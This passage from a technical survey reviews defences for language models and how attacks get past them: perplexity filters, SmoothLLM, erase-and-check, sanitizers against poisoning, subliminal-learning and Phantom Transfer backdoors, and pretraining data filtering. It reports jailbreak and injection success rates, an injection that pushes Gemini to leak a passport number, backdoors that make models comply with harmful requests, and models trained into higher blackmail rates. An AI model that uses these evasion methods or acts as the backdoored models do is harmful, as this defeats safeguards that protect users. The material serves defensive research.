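| SAA (long template and added string) | 57.9 | 0.0 | 84.9 | 3.1 | 82.4 | 3.1 |
| AutoDAN (evolved template) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 89.3 | 0.0 | 61.6 | 0.0 |
| PAIR (a model rewrites the request) | 6.9 | 3.1 | 66.0 | 18.9 | 56.6 | 18.9 |
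| TAP (PAIR with a branching search) | 5.0 | 1.9 | 70.0 | 14.5 | 69.8 | 20.1 |
| LatentBreak | 10.7 | 8.2 | 74.8 | 66.7 | 87.4 | 83.7 |

The filter did very well against most of these attacks. Even AutoDAN's prompts, which are designed to read naturally, contained short stretches of improbable text that the moving window detected. On Vicuna and Qwen, PAIR and TAP did worse after filtering than the plain request did.

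LatentBreak kept most of its success after filtering because it adds no string or template. Some of that success was not due to the attack, since Vicuna and Qwen also answered many of the plain requests. Llama 3 8B refused every plain request, so its results show the attack's effect more clearly. On this model, LatentBreak succeeded on 28.3% of requests before filtering and 23.9% after. LatentBreak's objective does not include perplexity, and Mura and colleagues expect that adding it would help the attack.

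The 0.5% false-alarm rate is uncertain because the threshold depends on about three of the 600 harmless prompts. All 600 came from standard instruction collections, so the same threshold could flag many more prompts in a service whose users send code or write in several languages.

Many attack papers test against a much weaker filter. *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025), for example, uses a GPT-2 filter that blocks prompts with an overall perplexity above 1,000. The first prompt in the worked example has a perplexity of 148, so it would pass with its 20 unusual tokens unchanged. An attack that gets past such a filter may still fail against a moving-window filter with a carefully chosen threshold.

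### Prompt injections and planted documents

Perplexity filters have done worse against prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini 2.0 without its other safeguards. The attacker shared a calendar event containing instructions to reveal the user's passport number. The filter flagged 1% of harmless text.

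Two of the three search methods, Actor Critic and TAP, produce instructions in natural language, while the third, Beam Search, adds a string of random-looking tokens. The static version of each attack targeted the undefended model, and the adaptive version targeted the model with its defence in place. Paraphrasing, another defence tested, uses a second model to rewrite the retrieved text before Gemini reads it. The table gives the success rate of the best instruction each method found.

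| Search method | Perplexity filter, static (%) | Perplexity filter, adaptive (%) | Paraphrasing, static (%) | Paraphrasing, adaptive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 65.4 | 75.0 | 53.0 | 31.2 |
| Beam Search | 97.8 | 68.0 | 17.6 | 4.8 |
| TAP | 99.8 | 62.4 | 77.4 | 95.2 |

Two of the three adaptive attacks did worse against the perplexity filter than their static versions. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended system gave the search a poor signal, much as gradient masking does for images. The adaptive figures are therefore weak evidence of the filter's strength. An attacker who knows the defence can still use a static attack, so the fairest estimate for each method is the higher of its two figures. By that measure, the filter stopped almost none of the Beam Search or TAP attacks.

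The Beam Search result is surprising because a perplexity filter should catch random-looking tokens. In earlier tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a filter detected 75% of Beam Search's instructions with no false alarms. But an attacker needs only one instruction to get through. If a search produces 20 instructions and the filter catches 75% of them, the attacker still has five to choose from.

Paraphrasing stopped most Beam Search attacks but not those from TAP, whose success rate rose to 95.2% when the search accounted for the paraphrasing. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text, including any hidden instruction, so paraphrasing can destroy a meaningless string but still pass on a plainly worded command.

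Documents planted in a search collection are also hard to catch by perplexity. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports that a threshold low enough to catch most of its planted passages would also flag a large share of genuine ones, and suggests this is because GPT-4 wrote much of the planted text. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the paper says the perplexities came from cl100k_base, which is a tokenizer and produces no probabilities. But the conclusion agrees with Mohanty and colleagues' later measurements on passages from the same attack.

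Three papers from 2026 reached similar results with other attacks:

- *Someone Hid It* (2026) altered single documents in collections of about 50,000. The changes raised every document's perplexity, but none exceeded the highest value among the genuine documents. Most would have survived even if the defender had deleted the 100 most improbable documents.
- *MemPoison* (2026) planted text in the long-term memory of AI agents. A strict threshold blocked some older attacks, but it could not stop this one without noticeably reducing the agent's usefulness.
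- *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) first tested planted text that was less probable than genuine documents, and so open to detection. Repeating the text within the document lowered its average perplexity to 14.4, below the average for genuine documents.

Repetition works because a language model can easily predict a passage that has already appeared in the text. Suppose the first copy has an average log-probability of −8 per token and each of four more copies has −0.5. The average over all five is −2, so the perplexity falls from 2,980 to about 7. A window over the first copy would still have high perplexity, since repetition only makes the later copies predictable. The result is therefore strong evidence against averaging over whole documents but much weaker evidence against windowed filters.

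### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM relies on the fragility of GCG's strings. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that randomly changing 10% of the characters in such a string could cut its success rate to below 1%. Ordinary requests usually remain readable after the same treatment. SmoothLLM turns this into a defence in four steps:

1. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt and changes a set percentage of the characters in each at random.
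2. It sends every copy to the chatbot.
3. A judge, which may be a list of phrases or another model, decides whether each answer is harmful.
4. It returns one of the answers that agrees with the majority, with ties counting as harmless.

Let $p$ be the probability that the attack fails on a single copy. If the copies are independent, the probability that the defence succeeds is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, p^{t}(1-p)^{N-t}.$$

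With ten copies, the chance that at least five stop the attack is 95% when $p = 0.7$ but only 15% when $p = 0.3$. The vote helps when most altered copies defeat the attack and makes things worse when most do not. Using 20 copies would lower the 15% to about 5%.

In the designers' tests, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. With only two copies of the prompt and 10% of the characters replaced, GCG's success fell to 14% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, whose prompts are fluent. It only halved PAIR's success on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it reduced it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Across four chatbots, SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success by 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter.

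A model that can understand a misspelt question can often understand a misspelt jailbreak too, which explains the weaker results on fluent attacks. Random character changes can even help an attacker. In an experiment on undefended Gemini 2.0, Shi and colleagues repeatedly removed vowels and changed capital letters in a simple injected instruction, keeping the best version. Its success rate on new conversations rose from 4% to 32% after 100 steps. The experiment did not test SmoothLLM.

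### The cost to ordinary users

SmoothLLM multiplies the computation needed for every prompt by $N$. Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one string, while SmoothLLM needs at most about 20 to defend against it. The comparison is less favourable once the string exists, because an attacker may reuse it on other requests, while the defender has to process the extra copies of every prompt, including harmless ones.

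Altered prompts also produce worse answers. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Larger changes lowered accuracy further. They could also lead to scoring errors, because some judges counted a chatbot's reply that the text was meaningless as a successful jailbreak.

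To avoid the loss in quality, Robey and colleagues tried a variant that answers the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. They report that this restored normal performance on an instruction-following test, with similar protection against GCG and PAIR. As described, however, this variant would give the attacker the harmful answer in exactly the cases where the vote would have blocked the attack, because a GCG string that fails on the altered copies still works on the original prompt. The version they tested presumably included another check, such as judging the final answer.

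### The adaptive test of SmoothLLM

GCG cannot attack SmoothLLM directly because SmoothLLM's random character changes and vote have no useful gradient. Robey and colleagues therefore built a differentiable substitute that randomly changes tokens instead of characters. The strings they optimized against this substitute were no more successful on SmoothLLM than strings made for an undefended chatbot.

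This is weak evidence of robustness. As with the image defence ME-Net, an adaptive attack that does no better than a standard one may be badly designed. An attack on a substitute can fail because the substitute behaves differently from the real system. A more demanding test would score each candidate string on many randomly altered copies and keep the strings that survive most often, which requires no gradient. It would also start from fluent prompts, since about half of PAIR's successes on two of the chatbots survived SmoothLLM without adaptation.

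Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, independently tested the claim that attacks are fragile. They changed different numbers of characters in GCG and PAIR prompts for 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Success fell steadily as they changed more characters, but it did not drop to zero at any particular point. For GCG on Llama 2 with randomly replaced characters, the success rate after $k$ changes was close to

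$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013.$$

The fitted curve gives a success rate of 4.4% after six changes and levels off at 1.3%. Another curve, fitted to tests that replaced a continuous block of characters, levels off at 4.3%. PAIR's prompts needed more changes than GCG's to reach the same low success rate.

### What SmoothLLM's certificate assumes

Robey and colleagues give a formula for SmoothLLM's success that assumes an attack is "$k$-unstable", meaning that it fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of the added string have changed. The chance of stopping the attack on one copy is then the chance that enough of the random changes fall inside the string. If a prompt has $m$ characters, $s$ of them in the string, and the defence changes $M$, this chance is about

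$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,s)} \frac{\binom{s}{i}\binom{m-s}{M-i}}{\binom{m}{M}}.$$

The small difference from their exact formula arises because a random replacement sometimes matches the original character. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character string, 24 changes and $k = 6$, the formula gives about 98%. A vote over ten copies then stops the attack almost every time.

Unlike the Gaussian smoothing theorem for images, SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the attack is fragile, which is the main thing a defender would want to prove. The guarantee is still useful for choosing the number of prompt copies once someone has measured how fragile an attack is.

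Kumarappan and Mehrotra relax the assumption by allowing an attack to still succeed with probability at most $\varepsilon$ after $k$ or more changes, which multiplies $p$ by $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the 98% becomes 93%, and the formula for ten copies still gives more than 99.9%.

That figure is only as accurate as the estimate of $\varepsilon$. The formula uses the failure rate of a single string over many random changes, but the measured rate is an average over many strings. Suppose 5% of strings survive every change and the other 95% survive none. The average is still 5%, but the vote stops only 95% of the strings, however many copies it uses. An attacker who finds one of the strings that survive can reuse it every time.

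The certificate also doesn't cover an attacker who knows the random changes in advance or adjusts the string in response to the altered copies during a single run. This exclusion is reasonable if the defender draws new changes for each prompt and keeps them secret, as Gaussian smoothing also requires. More seriously, the attacks used to measure $\varepsilon$ were not designed to survive character changes. An attacker who searched for strings that survive them could raise $\varepsilon$ while staying within the stated rules, and the published figures would no longer apply.

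### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed erase-and-check, a defence whose certificate does not depend on any assumption about fragility. It uses a safety filter, a model that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. To protect against a string of up to $d$ tokens at the end of a prompt, the defence checks the full prompt and every version with between 1 and $d$ tokens erased from the end. It blocks the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

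If the attacker adds 15 tokens to a harmful request and $d$ is 20, one of the 21 versions is the original request. If the filter recognises that request, the defence blocks the prompt, whatever the 15 tokens are. So a filter that recognises 90% of plain harmful requests gives a certified detection rate of at least 90% against any added string of up to 20 tokens.

The attacker can put the extra text elsewhere, which means many more checks are needed. For a prompt of 100 tokens, erasing every continuous block of up to 20 tokens takes 1,811 checks. If the extra tokens may be scattered, covering three takes more than 160,000 checks, and covering 20 takes more than $10^{20}$. Robey and colleagues considered the method promising but thought it required too much computation for most jailbreaks, because the computation grows with the length of the prompt.

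More checks also create more chances for false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. Errors on nearly identical texts tend to coincide, so the real figure should be lower. But erasing the end of a prompt can also change its meaning. If someone asks how a fraud works so that they can avoid it, the question may look like a request for help with fraud once the last clause is erased.

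The certificate gives no protection if the safety filter misses the original request, and theorems on prompt filtering show that a filter that uses little compute cannot recognise every harmful prompt. The certificate also covers only added text. LatentBreak rewords the request itself, so erasing tokens from its prompt may not recover anything the filter recognises.

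## Tests of data curation against poisoned training data

Perplexity filters and randomized prompts act when a prompt arrives, but a developer can also clean the training data before a model learns from it. The usual method against poisoning is data sanitization, in which a program removes suspicious examples and the developer trains on the rest. The program needs no examples of the attack, but it needs a definition of "suspicious", and an attacker can look for poison that falls outside it.

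### How poison filters choose what to remove

An outlier filter scores each training example for how unusual it is and discards the highest scorers. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five such scores for data in two classes, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018):

- the example's distance from the average of its class
- the same distance, measured only along the line that joins the two class averages
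- how badly a model trained on all the data fits the example
- how far the example lies outside the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data
- its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour

Other filters use a neural network's internal representations. Activation clustering sorts the representations of each class into groups and treats a group that looks out of place as poison. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which a class's representations vary most and removes the examples that lie farthest along it. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of a class is poisoned, and the average poisoned representation differs from the average clean one by a vector $\Delta$. The difference between the two groups adds

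$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\|\Delta\|^2$$

to the variance in the direction of $\Delta$. With 5% poison, a difference of length 10 adds 4.75, and a difference of length 2 adds only 0.19. If clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction, the first group of poison stands out clearly and the second hardly at all.

For text, a word-frequency check compares the suspect data with a trusted dataset and removes examples containing words that are unusually common in the suspect data. A language model can also read the examples and remove those that look wrong. Paraphrasing every example may disable poison that depends on exact wording, without removing any examples.

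*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that the filters based on distance, spectra and activations all assume that poisoned data lies far from clean data. Data poisoned with a trigger like Khaddaj and colleagues' hats need not meet that assumption.

### Attacks that stay inside the filters

Koh and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the filters and wants to raise a classifier's error rate by adding 3% more training examples. Some filters, such as the nearest-neighbour filter, depend on only a few nearby points. If the attacker puts six identical examples in one place, each has five neighbours at distance zero, so they all pass the filter. Filters based on class averages are harder to evade this way, because 3% more data barely moves an average. Against these, the attacker searches for the most harmful examples that stay within the filter's threshold.

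Koh and colleagues tested new attacks against filters that removed the most suspicious 5% of training examples in each class. The attacks still raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on a dataset of Enron spam and genuine e-mails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. None of the earlier attacks they tried got past the filters, so a static test using only those attacks would have made the filters look effective.

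These experiments used linear classifiers, and the attacker could see both the clean training data and the test set. The attacks' success also depended on the dataset. For two image datasets, earlier work had proved that no attack of this size could raise the error rate much if the defender combined two of the distance filters. Koh and colleagues also found that regularization, which limits how strongly a model can respond to any one example, can make poisoning more damaging, because a more constrained model is less able to fit the few poisoned examples.

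### Certificates from voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that does not have to recognise poison at all:

1. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of $k$ parts, using only the example itself.
2. The defender trains a separate model on each part.
3. The models vote on each new input.

Adding or removing one example changes only one part, so it can change only one model's vote. If that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. With $n_A$ votes for the leader and $n_B$ for the runner-up, the number of changes that cannot alter the answer is

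$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_A - n_B}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

If the vote is 150 to 80, 35 poisoned examples can at most produce a tie at 115 each. The guarantee therefore covers 35 poisoned examples if the tie-breaking rule favours the original leader, and 34 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, since it amounts to removing one example and adding another.

The guarantee does not depend on what the poison looks like or how the attacker designed it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool the models if they were trained without poison.

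The table gives results for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic sign images. The last column shows how many training examples the attacker can add or remove while at least half the test images still get predictions that are both correct and certified.

| Images | Training examples | Models | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85 | 448 |
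| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65 | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20 | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.90 | 4 |

Adding models adds votes but leaves each model less data to learn from. With 250 models on CIFAR-10, each sees about 200 images and classifies only 35% of images correctly. Nine changes are about 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training set, so the guarantee is small for tasks harder than recognising digits. It is much larger if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all the images without their labels. In that setting, 1,000 models voting together had 89% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a certificate against 392 changed labels.

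*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each example to train several models according to a fixed plan. Better voting schemes may bring little further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction takes at least $n$ clean examples, a training set of size $N$ can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned examples. If so, partitioning and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the models learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

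### How many poisoned documents are enough

An attacker may need very few documents to poison a large language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They poisoned the training data with 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

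The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data for two backdoors. One switched a model from English to German. Souly and colleagues added the other during fine-tuning to make a model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

To certify an answer against 250 added documents, the leading answer must be ahead by about 500 votes, so the defender needs at least 500 models even if they all agree. Souly and colleagues' largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that data among 500 models leaves 520 million tokens each, the right amount for a model with 26 million parameters under their rule of 20 tokens per parameter. A model that small would make a very poor chatbot. The theorem also covers votes among fixed classes, not the free text a chatbot writes.

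Splitting the data might help in practice with far fewer models. The certificate assumes that a single document can flip a model's vote, but in these experiments 100 documents could not plant the backdoor. With five models, an attacker would have to corrupt three, which would take 300 to 750 documents if each model takes between 100 and 250. That would make the attack only slightly harder, and no proof supports the estimate.

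These experiments measure how many poisoned documents an attack needs, not whether those documents would survive a filter. A perplexity filter would easily find documents full of gibberish. But because an attack needs so few documents, the filter has to catch nearly all of them. If an attacker plants 1,000 documents and the filter removes 70%, the remaining 300 are still enough.

### Preferences carried by harmless-looking data

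In 2025, researchers in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic reported that one model can pass a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to that trait. A "teacher" model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The researchers called this subliminal learning and warned that filtering the data might not remove the signal that carries the trait.

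Subliminal learning had seemed to require a teacher and student built on the same base model, which would limit its use in an attack. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the two need not share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. The effect can still be much weaker between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, and the Llama student did so in a few percent.

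Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, reported a stronger effect with ordinary text. A model with a hidden preference for a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, wrote short answers to everyday instructions, such as converting a temperature. The answers did not mention the target, but student models from several families picked up the preference when fine-tuned on them. When asked for a favourite, Qwen3 14B named Reagan 96% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 74% and Gemma 4 12B only 6%. Students trained on clean data never named him.

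Draganov and colleagues first checked that their filters could stop ordinary poisoned data. A word-frequency check and a language-model judge both removed every poisoned example from a dataset with an obvious trigger word. In two subtler datasets, a judge told how the attack worked also caught every poisoned example, but the word-frequency check caught none in one of them. In another test, an informed judge found all 1,035 examples of each of two covert codes and flagged no clean examples.

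None of these filters flagged more than 5.8% of the Phantom Transfer examples, even when the judge was told the target, the method and the model that wrote the data. The filters were close to useless here, because they flagged a similar share of clean data (3.6% for the word-frequency check and 7.8% for a judge given none of those details). However, Draganov and colleagues had already screened the data with GPT-5.1-mini, the same language model that served as the judge. The test is fair, since an attacker who knows the filter could do the same, but it gives little indication of how a different judge would perform.

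### Eleven defences against Phantom Transfer

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on data processed by each defence. SPECTRE refines the spectral signatures method, and isolation forest is a general outlier detector. "Informed" filters used knowledge of the attack that a real defender would lack.

| Defence | Catholicism (%) | Reagan (%) | Stalin (%) | UK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
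| Random removal of 10% of the data | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Word frequency | 72 | 84 | 59 | 36 |
| Word frequency, informed | 68 | 84 | 57 | 34 |
| Language-model judge | 74 | 62 | 47 | 34 |
| Language-model judge, informed | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| Isolation forest | 50 | 68 | 76 | 32 |
| SPECTRE | 56 | 82 | 57 | 36 |
| Spectral signatures | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
| Activation clustering | 56 | 64 | 49 | 30 |
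| Classifier trained on real poison | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |
| Paraphrasing | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |

Draganov and colleagues count eleven defences, but one of these, random removal, is a control. Each figure is based on about 50 questions, so the standard error is up to seven percentage points and many differences between rows could be due to chance. The overall failure is still clear, because students trained on clean data stayed near zero.

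Paraphrasing helped more than Draganov and colleagues' description of "marginal reductions" suggests. On GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the attack's success by more than half for three targets. Success rose for the UK, but this may be noise. Paraphrasing was less effective on the larger GPT-4.1, where the attack's success fell from 64% to 44% for Catholicism and from 80% to 60% for Reagan. The remaining effect suggests that part of the signal lies in what the answers say, not in their wording. The defender must also trust the model that does the paraphrasing, because its own preferences could enter the data.

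Auditing the finished model worked better than filtering in one case. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models directly about their preferences, a judge flagged a problem every time, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Direct questioning was much less able to detect a version of the attack in which mentioning Reagan triggers a preference for Catholicism. An auditor who does not know the trigger has little reason to mention it, and the same difficulty makes backdoors hard to detect in theory.

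### How far the result extends

Most of these datasets were entirely poisoned. Unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested, this attack depended on the share of poisoned data. In one comparison, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, which is 40% in both cases. Feng and colleagues also found that mixing in clean answers weakened the attack, and that small shares of poison had no effect. The two attacks probably differ because clean data seldom contains a backdoor's trigger and so does little to counteract the backdoor, whereas every clean answer can dilute a general preference.

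Phantom Transfer is therefore a threat mainly when an attacker supplies much of a fine-tuning dataset, for example by selling synthetic data. An attacker who can edit only a few web pages would do better with a backdoor. Voting between separately trained models would not help against a fully poisoned dataset, since every model would be trained on poisoned data.

The training method also matters, because a dataset that seems harmless under one method may be harmful under another. Feng and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on the pro-Catholicism data. With low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition, the student named Catholicism in 54% of answers, compared with 14% when they trained all the weights. With a larger addition, penalising its weights raised the figure from 26% to 52%. Like Koh and colleagues, they found that a constraint meant to limit what a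 model learns can help the attacker.

Draganov and colleagues tested only sentiment towards a target, in a setting that called for short answers. They have not shown that the method could plant something more dangerous, such as a willingness to sabotage code. They thought the examples looked benign but did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern.

### Traces that a better filter could find

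Feng and colleagues cite a follow-up investigation in which language models and people could often identify subtle traces of the preference by reading the data. In their own check, about one example in 200 contained a word such as "reverence" that points to Catholicism without naming it. A different judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rejected about half of a sample of these examples and 2% of the others. When Gemini filtered newly generated data, students named Catholicism about half as often. This result comes from one training run per setting, but it supports the view that the original judge missed evidence that a stronger judge could detect.

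A commenter on the post *Subliminal learning across models* argued that transfer between model families is better described as "subtle generalization". On this view, the student learns from faint associations in the text, which should be more predictable than a signal tied to one model's weights. The distinction matters to a defender because a judge built on any capable model might learn to detect such associations, but might be unable to detect a signal that affects only models of another kind.

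Filtering more aggressively may not be enough. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, studied traits that a student model accidentally picks up when a developer trains it on another model's answers. One student learned from a Gemma model to show negative emotion. Removing every answer that a judge flagged for negative emotion left the student with an average negative emotion score of 0.68 on a ten-point scale. Combining several judges' verdicts removed about twice as many answers but lowered the score only to 0.63.

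Conmy had more success replacing data. In a test where an AI agent has the opportunity to blackmail someone, training on Gemma's answers raised a student model's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 4% of prompts that involved role-play did not change the rate, but replacing their answers with a better-behaved model's cut it to 8.7%. Another student learned to deny facts that the Chinese government censors, and still denied about 35% of them after filtering. Adding 660 questions on the subject with honest answers reduced this to about 5%. Both remedies require the developer to know which trait to look for and which prompts affect it, and the link between role-play and blackmail was not obvious in advance.

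### Newer defences

Data attribution is meant to trace a model's behaviour back to the training examples that caused it, so it could in principle find poisoned examples that look normal. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that it cannot do so reliably. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports better results for STIFLE, a method that identified and prevented the transfer of hidden traits without harming performance on the intended task. The traits were animal preferences, so the result does not show that STIFLE would stop a backdoor.

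*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, which searches for a prompt that expresses the trait hidden in a dataset. SALVE recovered such prompts from preference data (pairs of answers with one marked as better), even when the trait passed between different model families. A developer could use the prompt to decide which questions to ask in an audit or which answers to rewrite. But the preference data came from a selection method published before SALVE, so these results do not show how it would perform against an attacker who chose data to mislead it.

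## Tests of data curation against dangerous knowledge

The developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before training, so that the model learns too little about it to be much use to an attacker. These documents are easier to find than poisoned text, which an attacker has disguised, because nobody writes a scientific paper to evade a filter.

Most safeguards other than data curation are applied after pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model gets nearly all its knowledge by learning to predict a huge collection of text. Developers then train the model to refuse harmful requests, which leaves the knowledge in place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports tests of safeguards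 designed to survive further training. With these safeguards in place, harmful requests succeeded less than 10% of the time without an attack, but 16% to 97% of the time under two simple attacks that involved no training.

Filtering is agnostic to the wording of an attack, because no rewording can make a model recall what it never learned. Its protection still depends on what the attacker has, which may include the missing material or a search tool that can find it.

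### The two-stage filter

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They chose biology that is harmless in itself but can stand in for knowledge of biological weapons. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms, and these stay in the training data.
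2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it scores as too close to the subject.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from general web text, and the last 50 billion contained more scientific and instructional material.

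The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and used only the blocklist. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the first part and 9.4% in the second, and much of what it removed must have been harmless biology. A milder version used the classifier in the second part only, which lowered the share removed there to 5.0%. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

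The usual test, WMDP-Bio, can overstate what a model knows. Each question has four possible answers, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest one gets 46% right. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version of the test, where the model rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance.

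### Attacks on the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Neither was clearly better against prompt attacks. Filtering did better against a version of GCG, and circuit breaking did better when the attacker put 16 example questions and answers before the real question.

Filtering had a much clearer advantage when the attacker could change the weights. Further training on harmful material had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps (weight updates) or fewer. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, for up to 10,000 steps, and report substantial resistance throughout. The test was demanding in one respect, because the attack text came from the same collection of documents they had used to compile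 the blocklist, and so almost perfectly matched what the filter removed.

Even fine-tuning on harmless data can disable a safeguard. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models gained no knowledge of the dangerous subject. This matters because many companies fine-tune open models for their own purposes.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information to the training data, using a language model to rewrite the scientific documents used to build the blocklist. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess better on the tests.

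### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues imitated a search tool by writing 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asking models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two defences cover different attacks. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

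O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing for questions that a single abstract can answer, but less so for a stronger model that can combine many documents and explain them to a novice, which these experiments did not test. The provider of a closed model could even benefit from the weakness by connecting the filtered model to a specialist database for trusted users only.

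Filtering also seems to stop models from learning facts but not behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. They hypothesise that detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can learn to be rude, or to help with any request, from almost any text.

### Filtering single tokens

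Dangerous information can also appear in a sentence or two of an otherwise harmless document, and models can learn from passages that short. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from short quotations in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tested this on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as the unwanted subject and trying to preserve biology.

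The researchers first used the internal features of an existing language model to label medical tokens in a sample of documents, then trained a small classifier on those labels and ran it over the whole training set. Their stricter method replaced each medical token with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict the original token. The milder method left medical tokens visible as context but did not train the model to predict them. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the model's ability in biology less than removing whole documents did.

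The largest model trained with the stricter method predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

The factor of 7,000 describes how badly a model learns medicine from a corpus with the medical content removed. It does not measure how hard an attack is, because an attacker can train the model on medical text afterwards. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical articles. To catch up with the unfiltered model, the strictly filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model protected by RMU, an unlearning method that tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. A model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, a far smaller advantage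 over post-training methods than O'Brien and colleagues reported. The two groups compared filtering with different safeguards, and one measured answers to questions while the other measured prediction of text.

A model with little medical knowledge could still learn to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the strictly token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it refused ordinary requests no more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

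### Training against the removed documents

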